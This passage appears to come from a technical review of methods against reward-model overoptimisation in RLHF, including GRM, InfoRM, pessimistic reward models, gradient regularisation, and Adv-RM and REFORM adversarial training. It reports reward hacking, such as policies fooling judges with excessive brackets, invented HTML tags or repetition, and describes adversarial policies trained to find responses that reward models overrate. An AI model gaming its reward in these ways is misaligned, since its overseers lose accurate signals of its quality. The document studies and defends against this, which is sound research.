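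In a less prominent but more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the language-model head on ordinary pretraining text, such as web pages, books and scientific papers, instead of the preferred responses. Feature protection gives a reason for this to help, but the derivation does not, because such text is not a baseline of responses to the prompts. With 400,000 pairs, this version scored 79.2 on HHH-Alignment and 74.3 on MT-Bench, about the same as standard GRM. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5 and 72.9, half of GRM's gain on the first test and nearly all of it on the second. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on text of any kind. The rest may come from using text that resembles the responses being scored, as Yang and colleagues suggest, and that would not require an adversary either.

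They also tested a loss without a language-model head, which adds $-\gamma\log\sigma(r(x,y_w))$ to the preference loss to raise the scores of preferred responses. It helped slightly with 400,000 pairs and not at all with 40,000. These results are not good evidence against the adversarial account, because the loss omits the partition function, which supplied the adversary. Raising every score by the same amount lowers the extra loss, so it does not specifically penalise overrated text. They did not test the exact adversarial term.

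Training the language-model head on the rejected responses, which are text of the same kind and quantity, would separate the two explanations. If the head only protects features, the gain should remain. If the derivation describes what is happening, most of the gain should disappear, because a baseline of rejected responses rewards whatever makes a response likely to lose. The runs with flipped labels partly tested this, since a quarter of the labels were flipped, and GRM still performed well. But in those runs the reward head learned from the flipped labels too.

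The converse experiment would keep the adversary and drop the text loss. Researchers could first train the reward head on a frozen network, so that the head is no longer random, and then fine-tune the whole model with and without the exact adversarial term, estimated from a trained policy's samples. Any difference in gold reward under PPO could then be attributed to the adversarial term rather than the text loss. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence favours feature protection over the adversarial explanation.

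### No test of a spurious feature

Yang and colleagues claim that their regulariser reduces overfitting to spurious features, but none of their experiments varies such a feature, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user, while holding quality fixed. The experiments with flipped labels do not test this claim either, because random flips weaken every correlation in the data. If long answers win 70% of pairs and accurate answers win 95%, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers these figures to 60% and 72.5%. A test of spurious features would strengthen one irrelevant correlation in the training data, break it in the test data, and check whether accuracy falls.

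Higher accuracy on HHH-Alignment could mean that GRM relies less on shortcuts, or equally that it preserved what the instruction-tuned base model had already learned about harmful or dishonest answers. The large gains on safety questions make the second explanation plausible. The repeated words in the PPO runs are a different kind of failure, an error on text unlike the training data, since ordinary preference data contains almost no such repetition.

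### Regularisers without a game

If the benefit comes from protecting the hidden states, there may be more direct ways to protect them. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalisation to the length of the hidden states. With a linear head, a reward is the product of the head's length, the hidden state's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so an unusually long hidden state can produce an extreme score. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the hidden states' lengths vary widely. To counter this, they propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which penalises the reward model when its scores in a training batch do not add up to zero.

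This penalty resembles the zero-average condition in the derivation of GRM's loss, which changed neither the predicted preferences nor the optimised policy. The same holds for a simple table of scores with one pair per prompt. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount until the pair sums to zero satisfies the penalty, but leaves an overrated third response exactly as far ahead as before. Any benefit must therefore come from how the penalty changes the network's weights. The proposed explanation is that discouraging outlying scores keeps the hidden states similar in length.

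Hong and colleagues group their tests by whether the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, or both are new to the reward model, and report better robustness in all these settings. On RM-Bench, a harder accuracy benchmark, their method gained more than 5% over plain Bradley-Terry training. A policy trained on the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model wrote answers 40% shorter, with a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, tried a closely related regulariser that penalises $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$ for each pair, with weights from 0 to 0.1, but left it out of the recommended recipe.

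An information bottleneck restricts how much the hidden states can carry. In InfoRM, the method of Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, the network converts each response into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector $S$, draws a sample from it, and computes the reward from the sample alone. With $\eta$ as the trade-off weight, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(s_w) - r(s_l)\big) + \eta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

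A response whose distribution is the standard Gaussian has zero KL penalty, but a sample from that distribution carries no information about the response. Moving the mean of one coordinate from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the penalty. The network therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

The bottleneck filters out information that does not help to predict the recorded labels, which Miao and colleagues describe as information irrelevant to human preferences. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ in some feature. Knowing which response has more of it reduces the best achievable preference loss by 0.49 if that response is preferred 95% of the time, by 0.08 if it is preferred 70% of the time, and by less than 0.001 if it is preferred 52% of the time. A bottleneck would discard the 52% feature first, which is useful if that feature is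 a chance correlation. But it would keep a 70% preference for length over a 60% preference for a genuine merit if the two took the same amount of information to represent.

InfoRM's experiments resemble GRM's. Miao and colleagues used proxy reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Under PPO, the gold score kept rising with InfoRM, whether or not 25% of the labels were flipped, while the ordinary reward model overoptimised. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model helped up to a weight of 0.001, but larger weights reduced the final gold score. They also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real human preferences. On questions about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's policy in 54.5% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's policy in 12.0%. Against an ensemble, the figures were 43.1% and 23.8%. InfoRM's derivation involves no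 adversary, yet its gold scores also rise under label noise, so this pattern is weak evidence that GRM works because of its adversarial game.

InfoRM's short vectors can also be used to detect overoptimisation. Miao and colleagues cluster the trained policy's responses, measure how far each cluster's centre lies from the nearest response of the original model, and add up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run with the ordinary reward model, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700, when responses began to appear far from the original ones. GPT-4 judged most of these outliers to be overoptimised. The method suits off-data errors because it measures distance from normal responses. It might not detect a policy's shift from 300-word answers to equally good 400-word ones if the original model often wrote both.

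## Pessimistic reward models: the lowest scores that still fit the data

Many reward functions predict the choices in a preference dataset about equally well but disagree about responses that the data hardly contain. Ordinary training picks one of these functions more or less by accident. A pessimistic method picks one that fits the data and gives optimised policies low scores relative to a baseline policy. The game between reward model and policy has this aim. GRM replaced the optimised policy with a separate language-model head, so its loss is no longer directly linked to the game, but other methods have kept that link.

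Pessimism addresses a selection effect. Suppose a familiar kind of response has a true reward of 1, which the reward model has learned correctly, and ten unusual kinds all have a true reward of 0. The data contain none of the ten, so their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. At least one will score above 1 about 82% of the time, and a policy that maximises the score will then switch from the familiar response to a worthless one. A pessimistic reward model would score all ten near the bottom of the range that the data allow, so the policy would keep to the familiar response. It would also do so if one of the ten had a true reward of 3, so pessimism can make the policy miss better responses.

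### The coverage guarantee

Let $V^*(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat V(\pi)$ its average learned reward, both relative to the baseline, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $\hat V$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the amount by which $\hat\pi$ falls short of some competing policy $\pi$ splits into three parts:

$$V^*(\pi) - V^*(\hat\pi) = \big[V^*(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V^*(\hat\pi)\big]$$

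The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned reward. The last part is the amount by which the reward model overrates $\hat\pi$, and ordinary training does not limit it. Under pessimism, the learned reward minimises $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ plus the preference loss divided by $\gamma$. The true reward can therefore give $\hat\pi$ a lower value than the learned reward does only if it fits the data worse. With enough comparisons, the true reward fits almost as well as any other, so the last part is small. The first part is the amount by which the reward model underrates the competitor, and it is small if the data represent the competitor's responses well.

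Liu and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, they prove that, with high probability,

$$V^*(\pi) - V^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt 6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the variety of reward functions the model can represent. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The proof is for the max-min game, and the bound also holds for the min-max version when the two games are equivalent.

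The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ measures how well the data represent the competitor. Write $e_r(y,y')$ for the amount by which a reward function $r$ understates the true reward difference between $y$ and $y'$. Then

$$C_\pi = \sup_r\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}$$

or zero if this is negative. A large value means that some reward function could seriously underrate the competitor while being nearly right on the recorded pairs. Suppose that for a single prompt the competitor always writes $a$, the baseline always writes $b$, and one pair in a hundred compares the two. A reward function that is wrong by one point on that comparison and right on all others has a typical error of 0.1 on the data, so $C_\pi$ is 10. If no comparisons link $a$ to $b$, even through other responses, $C_\pi$ can be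 infinite and the bound says nothing.

The data need to cover only the competitor. Covering everything that $\hat\pi$ could have written would be impossible for text. The guarantee also extends to new prompts, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest factor by which any kind of prompt becomes more common.

But the constants are enormous. With $R = 5$, the best possible coverage ($C_\pi = 1$) and a modest $\iota$ of 10, the bound is about $273{,}000/\sqrt N$, even without the KL term. The largest possible gap is 5, and the bound stays above that until $N$ reaches about three billion. The main cause is the factor $(1+e^R)^2$. When one response is much better than another, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices contain little information about the size of the difference. The theorem is good evidence that pessimism needs less coverage than ordinary training, but it gives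 no useful estimate of how any real model will perform.

### RPO and the response that nobody compared

Liu and colleagues do not train a separate reward model. In their practical method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), the language model in training defines the reward through the inversion behind DPO, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

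When the preferred responses are the baseline, the second term is an ordinary SFT loss. It trains the model towards the preferred responses themselves, whereas changing $\beta$ in DPO only changes how strongly each pair affects the model.

They illustrate the difference with three responses and a single comparison, in which an annotator preferred $a$ to $b$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
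| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy that minimises the RPO loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, the DPO loss reduces to $\log\big(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. This loss is lowest whenever $\pi(b)$ is zero, however the remaining probability is split between $a$ and $c$. The DPO policy in the table has an average true reward of 0.5, worse than the reference policy's 0.675. RPO's extra term, $-\log\pi(a)$, is lowest only when the policy always produces $a$.

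The example shows that the DPO loss permits a bad policy, but not that training would produce one. If the policy were a table with one adjustable number per response, gradient descent on the DPO loss would raise the number for $a$, lower the one for $b$ and leave the one for $c$ unchanged, so the probability of $c$ would shrink towards zero. In a neural network, raising $a$ can also raise $c$ because the responses share weights. The example also favours RPO, since $a$ happens to be the best response. If $c$ had a true reward of 2, RPO would still eliminate it.

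Liu and colleagues point out that, in real language models, the probability of the preferred responses falls steadily during DPO training but stays notably higher under RPO. This is weak evidence about overoptimisation because RPO trains that probability directly. They also compared the quality of responses using two models of about 7 billion parameters, and the differences were small but consistently favoured RPO. On 150 test prompts for each model, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answer to DPO's in 56% and 54% of cases, which is within sampling error of a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 were 23.3% for RPO and 21.2% for DPO with one model, and 15.5% and 15.4% with the other.

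### PET: fine-tuning a reward model against best-of-n

RPO produces a policy, so it cannot supply scores for training a different one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply pessimism to a standalone reward model. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts from an ordinary reward model and restricts the adversary to best-of-n sampling. In the notation used so far, the objective is

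$$\min_r\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{n,r}}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big)\Big\}$$

where $\pi_{n,r}$ draws $n$ responses from a fixed language model and keeps the one that $r$ scores highest. The objective has no inner maximisation because best-of-n has already solved it. For any given set of $n$ responses, no other way of choosing can yield a higher $r$ than choosing by $r$ itself. For the same reason, training does not have to differentiate through the selection.

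For each prompt, the procedure samples 64 responses and picks the winner, then samples one response from the baseline, which is the same supervised model at a lower temperature. An update lowers the winner's score relative to the baseline response's while keeping the preference loss low on a batch of recorded pairs. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and report that the resulting, more pessimistic reward model had a final preference loss as low as the ordinary one's.

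This adversary is much easier to train against than a reinforcement learning policy, but it is weaker. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 from the model it samples. A flaw that occurs in one response in a thousand would appear for about 6% of prompts, often enough to correct it, while a flaw that occurs in one response in a million would appear about once in 16,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning can reach responses with such rare flaws gradually, if each step towards them raises the score.

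PET's guarantee resembles the earlier one but compares the result only with other best-of-n policies. The proof also has a gap, because one step requires the learned reward to be the worst case for the learned policy. In a min-max problem this holds only if the min and max can be swapped, and Xu and colleagues omit the convexity condition that guaranteed this in the earlier theorem. Without that condition, as in the earlier example with $c$ and $d$, the policy could choose an unseen response that scores highly under only one of two equally good fits, even if that response is bad and the data cover a good alternative.

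The main experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries, and the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B for both policies and reward models. A larger language model judged each generated summary against the human one. The supervised model won 25.6% of these comparisons. Best-of-64 sampling won 32.0% with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the PET reward model. PET's advantage was 9.8 points with 16 samples and 2.6 points with 128. The ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at 128 samples, so PET's improvement in these runs did not come from preventing a collapse.

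The runs with PPO put more pressure on the reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

When trained without a penalty, the policy that used the ordinary reward model became nearly useless, but the one that used the PET reward model did not. This is the best evidence in the paper that pessimistic fine-tuning removes off-data errors. It is much weaker evidence that PET leads to better summaries, since a policy trained on an ordinary reward model with the usual penalty did almost as well. PET's policy won 57.2% of comparisons against that policy, but only 50.1% against one trained with DPO.

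Xu and colleagues also tested the method on IMDB film reviews, where the policy must continue a review positively. The sentiment model that labelled the preferences also measured the results, so the true reward was known exactly. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 93.5 for RPO. But PET's average over two random seeds was 96.1, which implies that the second seed scored about 93.9, below DPO's average of 95.0. The score measures only sentiment, so it would not reveal worse writing. The experiments used one small model and two simple tasks, so they do not establish that PET would withstand long training of a large model.

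### Does a pessimistic reward still need a KL penalty?

Xu and colleagues argue that a pessimistic reward model does not need a KL penalty. The penalty measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, which is only a rough guide to whether the reward model is wrong. It can therefore allow a bad policy near the reference and exclude a good one far away. If the reward model already gives doubtful responses low scores, adding a KL penalty only excludes good policies. Their PPO results fit this argument: PET's policy did better at a KL of 114 than at 11.6.

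They also point out that the KL term drops out of the bound without the penalty. That term hardly matters, since even for a competitor with a KL of 114, it would add only 114 to a numerator of about 273,000 in the calculation above. A looser upper bound is also not evidence of worse performance, and their theorem covers only best-of-n policies, not the PPO policy that reached a KL of 114.

The experiment shows that a policy can move far from its reference without becoming bad. The paper reports only one penalty weight other than zero, 0.05, so a weight between zero and 0.05 might have worked better than either.

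There are also reasons to keep some KL penalty. PET's adversary searches close to the starting model, but a policy trained without a penalty moves far beyond that region, where the scores are no longer guaranteed to be pessimistic. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. In the theory of the game, it also makes the best policy unique, which is why the max-min guarantee also holds for the policy trained against the min-max reward.

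For ordinary reward models, the evidence favours keeping some penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, note that some recent projects, such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped it when training with rule-based rewards, and warn that doing the same with learned rewards risks reward hacking. They also tested keeping the penalty but periodically resetting its reference to the current policy. In a gold-reward test on TL;DR, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight did as well. A penalty tied permanently to the starting model can evidently reduce quality a good deal. But the resets still restrain each stage of training, so this result is better evidence for loosening the penalty than for removing it.

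### Cautious policies with an unchanged reward model

Other methods leave the reward model's weights as they are and train the policy to allow for its errors. AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), works with the reward model's last layer. The reward is $w^\top e(x,y)$, where $e$ is the embedding, the vector that enters that layer, and $w$ holds the layer's weights. Comparisons constrain $w$ only in directions in which the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses differ. AdvPO records these differences in a matrix

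$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i (e_{w,i} - e_{l,i})(e_{w,i} - e_{l,i})^\top$$

and allows any weights $w$ with $(w-\hat w)^\top M (w - \hat w) \le B^2$, where $\hat w$ are the learned weights and $B$ sets the degree of caution. If $d$ is the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's and the baseline's responses, the policy's worst-case advantage is

$$\hat w^\top d - B\sqrt{d^\top M^{-1} d}$$

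When $\lambda = 1$, a unit shift in a feature that differs by one unit in 9,999 pairs is penalized by $B/100$. The same shift in an independent feature that never differs is penalized by $B$. The policy can therefore move freely where annotators have made many comparisons, but it is penalized heavily where they have made none. AdvPO applies the penalty to the policy's average embedding, which is less cautious than penalizing each response separately and adding up the penalties. It cannot detect a flaw that the embedding does not represent.

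Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set of possible rewards without reference to the comparisons. They assume that on the reference policy's responses the true reward has a known correlation $\rho$ with the learned one, and train the policy for the worst reward that meets this condition. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on those responses, the true reward must equal $\rho\,\hat r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$, where $u$ is uncorrelated with $\hat r$. The adversary chooses $u$ to count against whatever the policy does beyond following $\hat r$, and the worst-case value becomes

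$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average squared relative change in the reference policy's probabilities.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and the learned rewards are normally distributed. A policy that keeps only the better-scoring half of the reference policy's responses has a worst-case value of 0.46, compared with 0 for the reference policy. Keeping only the top hundredth instead raises the learned reward from 0.80 to 2.67 but lowers the worst-case value to −1.78. Hard selection is therefore risky even with a highly correlated reward. A policy whose probabilities rise linearly with $\hat r$ incurs no penalty, because the second square root is then zero.

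The experiments covered four control problems, such as traffic and blood glucose, and one RLHF task in which a 70-million-parameter reward model stood in for an 8-billion-parameter one. The new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises the plain chi-squared distance, and similar true returns. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising because the method optimises for them. Part of the advantage came from better estimates of how far the policy had moved, since ORPO improved when Liu, Sun and Zheng trained its estimator for longer. In the RLHF task, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference policy's true return. Applying the method elsewhere requires a value for $\rho$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return ($\rho = 0.4$ for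 RLHF).

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation instead of defining a set of rewards. They subtract a multiple of the policy gradient's squared length from the training objective, which steers the policy towards flat maxima, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. They reason that two nearly identical responses should have nearly equal true rewards, so if the learned reward has a sharp peak, at least one of the scores there is wrong. The proof assumes continuous actions with a natural measure of distance, which text lacks. The method adds little computation. In one set-up, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

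They compared the method against a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and tuned each method's strength separately. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

| Policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

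The difference was larger when a small language model graded school mathematics answers. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs with a smaller policy, Ackermann and colleagues found that excessive brackets and invented HTML tags fooled the judge. The larger policy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Both penalties prevented collapse, but gradient regularisation, which does not penalise distance from the starting model, left the policy more room to learn. Nobody has tested gradient regularisation on top of a pessimistic reward model, so it is unclear whether the two methods correct the same errors.

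### Shortcuts that every fitting reward contains

Pessimism helps only where rewards that fit the data disagree. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, every reward that fits well favours length. A reward that ignores length raises the loss by about 0.082 per pair, or 820 over 10,000 pairs, which makes the recorded choices less probable by a factor of about $e^{820}$. A pessimistic method that requires a good fit will therefore reject it. A strong adversarial term can shrink the weight on length, as the earlier single-feature calculation showed, but it shrinks the weight on real merits by the same amount if they win equally often.

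The coverage guarantee does not contradict this, because it assumes that the "true reward" is the function that generated the annotators' choices. If the annotators favour length, that function rewards length, and the theorem guarantees a policy that does well by their biased standard. More data tightens this guarantee and also weakens the adversarial term, since the theorem sets $\gamma$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

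AdvPO has the same weakness. Length differs in most pairs, so its matrix assigns little uncertainty to the weight on length. Gradient regularisation may also miss the shortcut, because a reward that rises slightly with every added sentence has no sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues caution that their method could even favour flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not observe this. The correlated-proxy method differs because its set of possible rewards can include ones that contradict the annotators. But it has no information that length is the problem, so it can only restrain the policy in general.

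Pessimism can help with a shortcut if the data don't settle whether annotators were rewarding it. Suppose that in every pair the longer answer is also the more informative one, and that it usually wins. One reward that fits these data depends only on length, another only on information, and others on both. A policy trained for the worst case gains nothing from padding, which is worthless under the second reward, or from concise answers, because information without length is worthless under the first. It will therefore write answers that are both long and informative, like those the annotators preferred, until someone collects comparisons that separate the two features.

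## Training against the outputs of an adversarial policy

Nobody can compute the closed form exactly for text, and PET's best-of-64 sampling misses most rare flaws. Another approach is to train a real policy with reinforcement learning to find responses that the reward model overrates, then add those responses to the preference data as rejected responses and retrain the reward model. This search can find rarer flaws than sampling can.

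Good responses score highly as well as overrated ones, so each method needs a way to decide which of the adversary's responses are bad. Amodei and colleagues proposed human judgement in 2016, but that would be expensive at this scale, so recent methods automate the decision.

### How Adv-RM finds overrated responses

Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model. In their method, Adv-RM, the adversary looks for responses that the target model $r_1$ rates highly and the second model $r_2$ rates very low, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its reward is

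$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the target model's average score for responses to the prompt from the adversary's starting model. The constant $C$ is large enough to make any response scoring below $T(x)$ a bad choice.

Suppose $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 25$. A good answer that both models score at 1.5 gives the adversary a reward of −13.5. A strange answer that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second model gives it 20.5. An answer that both models score low, at −1 and −3, gives it −26. The adversary therefore learns to write the strange answer.

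Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. At 10, lowering the second model's score by 0.1 increases the adversary's reward as much as raising the target's score by a full point, so the adversary mostly learns to produce text that the second model scores very low and the target still scores above average. With equal weights, it could instead produce good responses that one model merely scores higher than the other. In a synthetic test with a gold model, equal weights reduced the strict attack success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

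Bukharin and colleagues then filter the adversary's responses, keeping only those that the target scores above $T(x)$ and whose weighted difference $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each surviving response becomes the rejected half of a new pair. The preferred half is an ordinary response whose score is above average but lower than the adversarial response's, so the target initially ranks every new pair incorrectly. Adversarial Preference Optimization, by contrast, treats all the policy's outputs as worse than its golden responses.

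Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 new pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. In the next round, they attacked this new model. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

This alternation approximates the min-max game. The new pairs serve the same purpose as the adversarial term, with the adversary's responses in place of the best policy's and ordinary responses as the baseline. But $r_2$ appears only in the adversary's reward, so the two players no longer compete over the same quantity. The minimax theorem from the earlier game therefore does not apply, and nothing guarantees that the rounds converge.

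Keeping the old pairs in the data makes cycling less likely. In the earlier example with $c$ and $d$, a reward model that has learned to reject $c$ would keep doing so while it learned to reject $d$.

### Attacks on leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench at the time. For each model, four annotators judged 50 pairs without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged responses to 128 prompts, and a preference counted only if it held in both orders of presentation. The table gives the share of attacks in which the judge ranked the adversarial response below the ordinary one.

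| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The reward model with the unusual 24% result had a flaw that made it tolerate gibberish in the middle of a long text. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may also fool the judges, which would make the attacks look less successful than they were. If so, in a study that relies on a single AI judge, a reward model could appear robust only because the judge misses the same errors.

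Ordinary reinforcement learning found far fewer of these errors. A policy trained against the target for three times the optimal number of steps succeeded in only 18 to 24% of the human-judged comparisons. In the synthetic test, its strict success rate on new prompts was 1.3%, compared with 100% for Adv-RM, and its responses were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds many flaws that a normal policy would not reach, at least in a run of that length. Correcting these flaws is useful only if it also helps against the policies developers actually train.

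### What retraining achieved and cost

The retraining experiments used reward models with 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the method would repair the three large ones. With real preference data, policies trained on the Adv-RM reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. RRM, a method that adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. In the synthetic setting, Adv-RM raised the peak gold reward only slightly. Its main benefit was that gold reward fell much less after the peak, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from it.

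Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Scores improved on the harder chat questions and on reasoning, but fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoints to keep, so the gain is weak evidence that accuracy improved, though it suggests that the added pairs did not reduce accuracy much.

The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Of the additional 448 hours, 384 went to training the two adversaries and 64 to retraining the reward model twice. If the flaws differ between reward models, each new one needs its own adversaries and retraining.

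Policies did best with about 1,000 added adversarial examples and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples are so similar that adding many of them causes overfitting. This is plausible, because once an adversary has found one trick that works, training does little to make it find another.

### Does disagreement reveal bad responses?

Adv-RM assumes that strong disagreement between two reward models indicates a low-quality response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the adversary's responses. They conclude that only strong disagreement is informative, which also counts against ensemble methods that penalise disagreement throughout policy training.

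The second correlation, −0.70, may mostly show that the second model gives bad text low scores, because the target's scores were similar for both sets of responses and the adversary was trained specifically to lower the second model's scores. The paper also uses one symbol for both the plain gap between the models and the weighted difference, so it is unclear which of them these correlations describe.

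Sometimes the second model is wrong. If an excellent but unusual answer scores 2 on the target and −2 on the second model, the adversary receives a reward of 22, and the answer can enter the data as a rejected response. Retraining then trains the target to make the same mistake as the second model. For the 340-billion-parameter target, people did not rank the adversarial response lower in 21% of pairs. Some were probably ties, but a few hundred doubtful labels among 1,000 would be a real drawback.

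Errors that both models share are a bigger problem. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss them. A large $\lambda$ makes this more likely by training the adversary to avoid them. Suppose both models learned from the same annotators to add 0.85 standard deviations to the score of a long answer. At $\lambda = 10$, padding an answer changes the adversary's reward by $0.85 - 8.5$, or −7.65. Training therefore pushes the adversary toward short answers, which don't reveal the bias. A second model trained on other people's preferences would help only if those people did not share the bias.

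The method is better suited to errors outside the training data, because two models have no common reason to extrapolate in the same way. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and that attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. This is partly a result of the design, because the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model used the 70-billion-parameter one as its second model, so the adversary had selected responses to which the smaller model gave low scores.

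### Labels from a policy with reversed preferences

REFORM, the method that Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduce, needs no second reward model. It starts with a policy trained on the preference data with every label flipped, which should produce bad responses. The reward model then steers this policy towards bad responses with high scores. At each step, the method takes the five most probable next tokens and chooses the one that maximises

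$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{\le i}$ is the text so far including the candidate token, $\pi^-$ is the policy with reversed preferences, and $\alpha$ controls how fluent the text must be. The reward model was built to score complete responses, so its scores for unfinished text are only a rough guide.

REFORM also searches in the other direction, using a normally trained policy to find good responses with low scores. Adv-RM does not do this. In this respect, REFORM is closer to Dann and colleagues' objective, which counts errors in both directions.

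Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest preference loss, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence training most. They add a new bad response to the data if it outscores the original preferred response, and a new good response if it scores below the original rejected one. Retraining on the resulting dataset, which was about 10% larger, made 7-billion-parameter reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to odd capitalisation.

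Accuracy on unmodified test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which is within sampling error. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch on all the data. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than chance.

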